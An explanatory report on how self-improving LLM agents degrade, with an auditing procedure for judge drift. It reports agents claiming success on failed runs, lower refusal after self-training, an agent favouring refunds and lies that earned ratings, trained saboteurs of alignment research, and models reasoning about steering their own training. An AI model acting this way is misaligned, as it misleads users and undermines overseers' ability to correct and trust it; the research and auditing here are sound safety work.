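A stored error spreads because agents imitate what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that stored whole past attempts as examples. One wrote code to query hospital records, one predicted a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but when the old output was wrong, the agent may copy the error and store the copy as another example.

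They measured the damage in the driving task by replacing the outputs in retrieved examples with the correct paths. Agents using their own stored outputs did worse than agents using the corrected ones. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every attempt or when a language model chose which attempts to keep. The gap closed when the agent stored only attempts close to the correct path.

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose a household robot wrongly notes that mugs are usually in the fridge. It searches the fridge first on its next ten tasks and finds a mug there once. If a developer deletes the note but keeps the ten logs, a model that looks for patterns in them may again conclude that the fridge is a good place to start. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They found the association between earlier and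 later lessons that this mechanism predicts, but it does not prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

Their remedy is to keep the logs and outcomes but not the lessons. For each task, the agent either reads relevant logs directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which the system discards afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that stored the guidance, using household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop:

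| Model and tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the method averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for memories of logs alone and 49.0% for memories of lessons alone. Discarding guidance prevents the agent from reusing a bad lesson directly, but the lesson's effects remain in the logs, so the fridge searches could still mislead the robot.

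### When a correct record goes out of date

A lesson that is accurate when an agent writes it can become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a small calendar, to-do or email service, and then a similar task after the service had changed without notice. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again, although the tool description in its prompt now listed "guests". The service ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants, but the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

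In some tests, the documentation listed the allowed values without their meaning, such as a priority from 1 to 4 with no indication of which end was highest. Agents with no experience then succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with the old version lowered it to 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting. More experience made the problem worse: success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

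The experience these agents first stored was accurate, because the earlier call had worked. Later records, however, could easily favour what the agents already believed. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. A memory that relied on the agent's own report would store those 347 failures as further evidence for the outdated call.

Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised its success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling it to read back the saved result and fix any mismatch raised the rate to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

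Many studies give agents a history that the researchers wrote instead of letting them gain their own experience, and this can hide the failure. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history that included a step to check the result, agents copied the check along with the outdated call and usually caught the error. Outdated experience then lowered performance by 11 percentage points compared with valid experience, about a fifth of the 54-point drop seen when agents had done the earlier task themselves.

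### One strategy crowding out the others

An agent can also keep its record as numbers. Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, gave the model DeepSeek-chat 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Each had a weight equal to its probability of being tried. GPT-4o compared every answer with one produced by the step-by-step strategy. The program multiplied the chosen strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win or 0.96 after a loss, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1.

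After 16 rounds of text and visual tasks, the step-by-step strategy held 48.4% of the weight, while three strategies designed for visual tasks together held 9.1%. Liu calls this evaluator preference collapse. The update rule creates a feedback loop. A win raises a strategy's weight more than a loss lowers it, so a strategy that wins half its comparisons gains 2% on average each time the agent tries it, before rescaling. Strategies with more weight are tried more often, which gives them more chances to grow.

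The 48.4% figure is weak evidence about the judge's preferences. It comes from one short run, and the winning strategy was also the baseline, so GPT-4o sometimes compared two answers produced by the same strategy. Liu reports that random verdicts also concentrated the weights, and did so more than DeepSeek's verdicts on its own answers.

The figure also does not fit the published rule. If all 11 strategies start with equal weight, each has odds of 1 to 10. Sixteen wins in a row multiply those odds by 1.08¹⁶, or about 3.4, which gives a weight of about 26%. The study therefore usefully describes how such a record could collapse, but does not reliably measure how fast.

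### What to store and what to delete

Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which attempts enter memory and which ones leave it. The external check compared each attempt with the known answer. The last two rows add a rule that deletes an example once the agent has used it several times with poor average results, as scored by the same judge or check:

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
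|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples and add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store attempts that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store attempts that passed the external check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Language-model judge, plus deletion by later results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| External check, plus deletion by later results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

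Storing everything did worse than learning nothing new on all three tasks, though the difference on network attacks was negligible. The language-model judge helped a great deal with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with only its starting examples. The external check gave the best results on all three tasks.

Deleting examples based on their later performance relies on the same judgement as storing them. It improved all three agents when the external check was used, but harmed two of them when the language-model judge was used, probably because the judge's errors now also removed good examples. Deleting rarely retrieved examples was safer. It shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by no more than 1.5 points, but it doesn't identify errors.

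An external check of the outcome can still approve bad reasoning. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, found cases on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, in which the checker accepted "N/A" as correct although the agent's search was incomplete or had crashed. If a memory system uses this verdict, it stores the run as a success, and the agent may learn to give up early. Access to the correct answer does not solve the problem. ReasoningBank and another system, Agent Workflow Memory, received official outcomes and reference answers while building their WebArena memories. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they scored 64.4% and 64.0%, against 64.2% for an agent without memory.

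Song and colleagues' system, Hippo, scored 72.9%. It makes eight attempts at each task and has a judge examine the reasoning as well as the result. When some attempts fail, or succeed for the wrong reasons, it compares all eight to write a lesson. It then checks the new lesson against similar ones in memory and replaces those that overlap or conflict. Replacing the judge's assessments with plain success and failure labels reduced success by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website. The drop was largest on the map site, which also had the most false successes.

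Memories that only grow can become harmful even if they help at first. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 programming tasks. The memory systems ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory improved its results at first but later pushed them below those of an agent without memory. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, while Hippo, which deletes entries, held 83. Hippo then solved 82% of a fixed set of unseen tasks, 16 percentage points more than a version that never deleted anything. Constant revision also hurt results on WebArena, where a version that could repeatedly rewrite its existing entries scored 54.6%, almost ten points below an agent without memory.

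Even a lesson that people have verified may be of little use on other tasks. Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson or change that they could not confirm as correct. In all five set-ups tested, this modestly improved the agents' success when they retried the tasks they had failed. On new tasks, four of the five ended no better than an agent with no memory, because the lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on new tasks, which gives developers a reason to store verified successes as well as corrections.

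## Cases of unwanted habits and weakened safety

Most of the loops described so far went wrong on the task they were meant to improve. A loop can also change behaviour its developer isn't measuring, while scores on the task hold steady or rise. In one case, a verbal tic spread through several versions of ChatGPT. In others, agents practised on harmless tasks and then refused fewer harmful requests.

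### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked staff to include those words in their check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found especially alarming at the time.

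With GPT-5.4, the words became even more common. This time OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful and not to take itself too seriously. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

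The instructions explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have responded to playfulness in general. Scoring the same answer twice, once with the goblin and once with an ordinary word in its place, would show whether the word itself raised the score.

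The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower starting point without the instructions. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from the rewarded condition to the other. That is plausible, since both conditions share the same weights, but only a run without the Nerdy reward could rule out some other cause that raised both.

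OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those contain creatures, so the model writes about creatures more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and the habit grows stronger. Measurements show that mentions rose during training, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with the two words. The claim that reusing answers strengthened the habit is an inference. OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without those examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse contributed.

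Reuse alone would not be enough, since training a model on its own unfiltered answers should on average leave it unchanged. Either the reused answers mentioned goblins more often than the model's ordinary ones, perhaps because the model wrote them under the Nerdy instructions or because the reward helped to select them, or they passed the habit to a new model that did not yet have it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI had to use a prompt instruction to suppress these mentions.

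Retiring a personality changes the prompts a model receives but leaves the habit in its weights. A word filter catches only the tics that someone has noticed. OpenAI's search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The model's preference for goblins came from a reward signal, and nothing in the case suggests that the model held any belief about goblins. The reward could equally have favoured creature words in another model's answers. If the habit also reinforced itself, it did so when developers used the model's answers for further training.

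### Less refusal after harmless practice

Mentioning goblins too often does little damage. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-improvement also weakens safety. The paper uses *misevolution* for cases where an agent that improves itself drifts into unintended behaviour that is undesirable or harmful.

Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after training with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, so correctness does not depend on the model's own judgment. After training, all the models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

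The researchers also ran the training themselves on two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps. They tested the models every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and the share of safe answers declined gradually. A short round of safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before Absolute-Zero.

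SEAgent, a computer-operating agent that practises on progressively harder tasks of its own, changed in a similar way. Before self-training, it explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

An agent that changed only its notes showed a larger drop in its refusal rate. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those notes in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of the responses given with the notes were neither refusals nor successes.

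Besides the notes, the longer prompt included a statement that the model could learn from "previous successful" tasks. Some of the effect may come from that encouragement or from the extra length. When the researchers told the model to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked whether length was to blame. Their agents collected lessons from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and then received harmful requests. As a control, the researchers removed the lessons and padded the ordinary instructions to the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

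| Model | Web: no lessons | Web: lessons | Web: padding | Household: no lessons | Household: lessons | Household: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

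Padding made little difference, so the content of the lessons mattered. Zhao and colleagues point out that lessons from harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but never when to decline one. Retrieving more of these lessons at once made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

Part of the measured decline in safety reflects an increase in competence. An agent that attempts something dangerous but gets the syntax wrong counts as safe on such a test. The researchers read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly shown the agent how to write a valid command, so an action that used to fail now went through.

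One remedy is to store refusals as well. When agents faced a mix of harmless and harmful tasks, lessons from refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

### Copying what earned praise

A record of past ratings can also lead an agent to act against the person it is serving. Shao and colleagues built 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of three successful and three failed interactions, with the success rate of every available action, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested breathing deeply. Across the models tested, an average of 71.8% of responses followed the history at the expense of the user or the business. None did so when the history was removed. Reminding the models to decide independently lowered the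 rate to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, and in the customer-service prompt they defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. The experiment therefore shows that models will follow a misleading record when given one, but it does not measure how often an agent would write such a record itself. Hand-written histories understated the damage in the calendar experiments by Xu and colleagues, but here they probably overstate it, because the researchers chose cases where past praise and good conduct conflict.

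In a simulation of customer service, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built its own history over 100 rounds. Its safety on ten test questions held steady until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, according to the logs. That one rating was apparently enough for it to associate refunds with good ratings and begin to favour them whatever the customer asked.

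The customers and their ratings were also simulated, so the ratings depend on the instructions the customers were given. The rating instructions that Shao and colleagues print with this simulation are for a sales scenario, and they tell the customer to give high marks only if the agent lies about what a drone can do. An agent that learns to lie from such ratings has correctly learned what they reward.

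### Selection, forgetting or ordinary fine-tuning

Flattering selection probably does not explain the decline under Absolute-Zero, because the interpreter judged the solutions. The narrow range of tasks is a more likely cause. Training only on coding problems never rewards a refusal, so even a perfectly accurate selector would not preserve the habit of refusing.

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that later training easily erodes it. For SEAgent, they mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability that its new training doesn't exercise. The gradual decline over 200 steps fits this account, but it would fit equally well if any further training on code had the same effect, whoever wrote the tasks. Testing this would require training a second copy of the model for as long on coding tasks written by people. Shao and colleagues compared each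 model with its own earlier version, so their results do not show that self-generated data are worse than other data.

Forgetting is also an odd description for several of the models, which were base models and had little to forget because developers usually add safety training later. Their answers may instead have become more coherent and more compliant, as with the household agents that learned to format a command.

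For agents with written memories, neither forgetting nor fine-tuning can be the cause, because the weights stayed the same.

The clearest evidence for selection comes from a system that redesigned its own workflow. AFlow, a search method, ran for 20 rounds to find a sequence of steps that would improve Qwen2.5-72B's results on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generates three answers and has the model combine or choose among them. The refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% with the original single step to 5.6% with this workflow. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step preferred detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail.

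This effect alone could have lowered the refusal rate to about the 5.6% observed if the three answers to each request were independent. If each had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the choosing step passed over refusals whenever it could, the final rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. But the tests used a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which repeated answers to one request are nearly identical, so something else in the new workflow probably contributed. Telling the choosing step to consider safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

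### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI's word filter relies on a habit being visible in the text that spreads it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they named *subliminal learning*. A teacher model with a particular trait writes data that never mention the trait, and a student model that trains on the data acquires it anyway. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models:

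1. The teacher's prompt tells it that it loves an animal, such as cats, and thinks about it all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, until 10,000 examples remain.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the number lists without ever seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, and collect 100 answers to each.

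For Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best configuration with the model's default prompt. Preferences for other animals transferred less reliably, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

Transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes in summarising Cloud and colleagues' results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. The love of wolves slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on its internal wiring. Training on those numbers can give a student with the same wiring the same bias, but for a different model the shift is just noise. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the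 signal because the information lies in the exact tokens, not their meaning. Most of it is in the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. If the student's training skips those positions, the transfer largely disappears.

Self-training loops often meet the shared-base condition, because teacher and student are versions of one model. In a plain loop, the teacher has no trait that the student lacks, so there is nothing to transmit. The risk arises when a model writes training data under special instructions and a later version learns from the data without those instructions. Answers written in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality would fit this description if OpenAI reused them this way. However, anyone can find the mentions of goblins by searching the text, so a hidden channel isn't needed to explain their spread.

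Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained the students with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. Wolves made up 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect vanished. They suggest that at intermediate ranks, the adapter matches the teacher's digits through a change that also carries the teacher's preference.

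The prompt mattered as much as the rank. Rank-32 students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt and in 12.9% with no prompt. Rank-8 students trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a student under one prompt could easily miss a trait that appears under another.

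These results do not establish how far the problem extends to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

It is also not always clear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a teacher's love of owls comes with a focus on owls as a topic, so a student that names owls may have picked up the topic without the affection. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often raises related traits as well. A student whose teacher's favourite colour was emerald may become more likely to name similar colours, which a test for emerald alone would miss. An auditor may not need to guess the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits without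 access to the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA weights with directions that stand for words in the base model.

### Whether models have chosen training data on purpose

None of these cases requires a model to know how its data will affect a later model. It would be more serious if a model deliberately chose data to influence its successor, and Claude models have the opportunity because Anthropic already uses them to generate training data for their successors and to assess their alignment, according to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026). They tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model that was sabotaging this work. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, so the result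 is only weak evidence that audits would catch a model that tries to conceal its sabotage.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The researchers instructed Claude to write the data, so the experiment is evidence of what a model can do on request. No published case shows a model selecting or writing such data unprompted in an ordinary training loop.

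Some models reason unprompted about how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports examples from transcripts of routine safety tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of attempts to work out what earns reward during reinforcement learning. In their examples, the model appeared to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to protect those. Nothing the model did in these tests went into a training set.

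*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026) describes the closest case inside a real training run. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked OpenAI to exclude its outputs from training or to give an attempt a negative reward. These requests show awareness of how selection works, but asking for a penalty is hardly self-flattery, and a request does not give the model control over which data OpenAI keeps.

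## How to test a loop's scores against hidden answers

A loop's pass rate can rise because the model's answers have improved or because the selector accepts more wrong ones. An auditor can tell which has happened by marking the same answers again against a hidden anchor, a set of trusted answers kept out of the loop. The test is invalid if anything in the loop can adapt to the anchor, so the auditor does much of the work before the first round.

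### The procedure

1. Draw the loop and mark every point where the model can affect its own score. It may write the questions as well as the answers, judge them, set the cut-off or edit the test code. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that improve other agents, warns that an agent able to change the evaluator or weaken a theorem's statement can raise its score without improving.
2. Reserve the anchor before the first round, from a source the model did not write, and check that its questions do not also appear in the training data. The model may have met public benchmarks in its original training, so recent material is safer. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, included competition problems published after their model's training data ended.
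3. Give the anchor to someone who does not tune the loop, and store it where the training programs cannot read it.
4. Write down the stopping rule and how many times you will apply it.
5. In each round, have the current model answer the same anchor questions, using a copy whose weights and memory cannot change. Score every answer with the selector and against the anchor.
6. Record the pass rate, accuracy, TPR, FPR and gap, along with the versions of the model, selector and prompts. Count unfinished answers separately. In *Phantom Gains*, a fixed length limit made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one.

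### A worked audit of 400 items

Suppose an auditor has reserved 400 mathematics problems with a textbook's answers, and the model judges its own solutions. The results (invented here) are:

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% (240 correct) | 61% (244 correct) |
| TPR | 0.90 (216 accepted) | 0.95 (232 accepted) |
| FPR | 0.45 (72 of 160 accepted) | 0.77 (120 of 156 accepted) |
| Pass rate | 72% | 88% |
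| Judge–truth gap | 12 points | 27 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 66% |

To find out whether chance could explain the wider gap, give each item a value of +1 if the selector accepted a wrong answer, −1 if it rejected a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these values. If *b* is the share of items with +1 and *c* the share with −1, then

standard error of the gap = √[(b + c − gap²) / n]

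Round 1: √[(0.18 + 0.06 − 0.12²) / 400] = 0.024, or 2.4 points

Round 3: √[(0.30 + 0.03 − 0.27²) / 400] = 0.025, or 2.5 points

If the two samples are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 15-point rise is then about 4.3 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

The samples are not independent, because both rounds use the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference question by question. If the values in the two rounds correlate at 0.5, this reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 2.5 points.

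The auditor should conclude that the higher pass rate is no evidence of better mathematics. Accuracy rose by one point, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 6-point fall to an 8-point rise, which is also too wide to show that accuracy stayed the same. To claim that, the auditor would have to decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as no change, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

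The selector has become worse at rejecting errors. In round 1, selection raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 75%, but in round 3 only from 61% to 66%. The auditor cannot tell from these figures alone whether the cause is flattery or leniency, but should stop the loop, keep the round-3 selection out of training and return to the last model that passed the stopping rule. The developer can then look for the cause and repair the selector, but should confirm the repair on items that nobody used to design it.

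### Setting the stopping rule

Checking after every round raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of repeating a significance test after every new observation, and found that it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

For a loop of up to ten rounds, a simple rule is to stop if the gap has risen by more than three standard errors since round 1. With 400 items, that is a rise of about 10 points. The total chance of a false alarm is then at most 1.4%. The worked audit would trigger this rule.

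Li uses a betting test for continuous monitoring. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, at each new item, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake as often as they like and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

A rule that stops only on evidence of harm lets a slightly worse model through when the evidence is weak. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite default for robots and driving systems. An evaluator hidden from the loop compares the old and new versions. The new version stays only if the test confirms a gain, so an undecided test means going back to the old one. On 76 pairs of simulated driving systems whose true difference was known, the test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses.

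A cautious test can miss small gains. In one driving loop that did improve, the hidden test accepted all 11 first steps but left the 21 later ones undecided. The final system scored 0.674 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.638. When the test used true scores on the loop's own data, it accepted more updates and the final score was 0.689. With the loop's learned judge, the final score was only 0.649, because the judge rejected most of the real gains.

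### Frozen judges and frozen models

The auditor can repeat Zhou's check by giving the round-3 answers to a frozen copy of the round-1 judge. A false-positive rate near 77% suggests that the errors have become more convincing, while a rate near 45% suggests that the judge has become more lenient.

The reverse check has the current judge score a fixed set of old answers with human ratings. Because the answers stay the same, any change in its scores must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher marks. With 200 old answers, one of them re-scored for every five new items, the check detected the replacement in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 old answers and one check per 20 new items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text. Old answers cannot contain errors that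 the model learns to write later, so a self-training loop needs both checks.

A commercial judge may also change without notice. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, measured how far an agent's preferences among strategies carried over between text and visual tasks when GPT-4o judged its work. The carry-over was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the named model version was the same. Liu attributes the change to a silent update, but those runs reached GPT-4o through an intermediary service, and a rerun through another service in late June found the strong effect again, so a fault at the intermediary is also possible. Liu recommends recording the judge's version, using judges from two model families and repeating the baseline every month, which is sound advice in either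 case.

A developer who wants to improve the judge should change it only at planned points. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets agents and their evaluators develop together but keeps the scoring criterion fixed within each stage. An auditor can then score the last model of a stage with both the old and new judges, so that the auditor does not mistake the effect of changing judges for progress in the model.

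The test also needs a frozen copy of the model for comparison. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, with no training between runs, and took one answer per problem at the setting meant to remove randomness. The model appeared to have learned six problems and lost nine. Much of this variation came from how the server batches requests. In a direct test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When they sampled 128 answers per problem, only one problem appeared to change.

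Measured against this background, self-training did real damage. Between 88 and 106 of 1,163 problems went from solved to unsolved, compared with 8 for the frozen model. (The set deliberately favoured borderline problems, so these are not typical rates of loss.)

Comparing a frozen model with itself once may not be enough to reveal a scoring rule's false discoveries. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that counted a problem as newly solved only if the original model had failed all 128 attempts and the later one succeeded at least twice. The rule produced no false discoveries in one comparison of the frozen model with itself, but its false discovery rate over 110 such comparisons was 5.8%.

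### Choosing the anchor items

The number of items depends on the smallest rise in the gap that the auditor wants to catch. With the three-standard-error rule,

n = (3 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / δ²

Here δ is the rise, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the item values in the two rounds (0.226 and 0.257 in the worked audit). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 10-point rise takes about 710 items, and a 5-point rise about 2,850. With the 400 items in the example, the test would detect a true 15-point rise about 90% of the time.

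Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so four answers to each of 100 questions do not count as 400 separate items. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that treating them as independent understates the standard error.

The anchor also needs enough questions that the model gets wrong. If accuracy is 95%, the model gets only 20 of 400 items wrong, and a false-positive rate of 0.45 estimated from those 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Adding hard questions helps, but the auditor should report results on them separately so they don't distort the estimate of ordinary accuracy.

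The auditor should also split results by the model's confidence, because the average can hide a fall among the most confident answers, as it did for Sumit and colleagues. The most confident fifth of a 400-item anchor has only 80 items, so even the 6.7-point fall they measured would be about 1.1 standard errors. An auditor who wants to detect a fall in that group needs a larger anchor.

The trusted answers also need to cover unfamiliar questions. Huang and colleagues distinguish *judge error*, where the selector is wrong about the loop's own data, from a *transfer gap*, where a real gain on those data disappears elsewhere. In one set of driving runs, scores rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own test scenes but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, where the system had never trained. A judge that made no errors on the loop's own scenes would still have approved 8 of the 15 updates. Most of the drop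 also appeared on unseen recordings from the training cities, so the anchor needs new examples even if the setting stays the same.

### How an anchor wears out

An anchor can lose its value even if nobody leaks the answers, because the winner's curse applies to models as well as actions. If a developer tests 20 models on the 400 items and keeps the one with the best score, that score will probably be too high. When all 20 have a true accuracy of 60% and their errors are independent, it will be about 4.6 points too high on average. If the developer then designs the next versions around that result, they begin selecting for the quirks of those 400 items.

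Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, limit this effect by revealing only which candidate won a round, if any. With one candidate per round, ten rounds allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences of decisions. The search can depend on the hidden answers only through that sequence. Their method, REUSE, therefore divides a total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise:

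allowance per comparison = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here *t* is the round, *p* is the number of candidates accepted so far, *K* is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the *p* acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the allowance for a candidate in round 10 after two acceptances is about one in a million. Later candidates need much stronger evidence from the same anchor.

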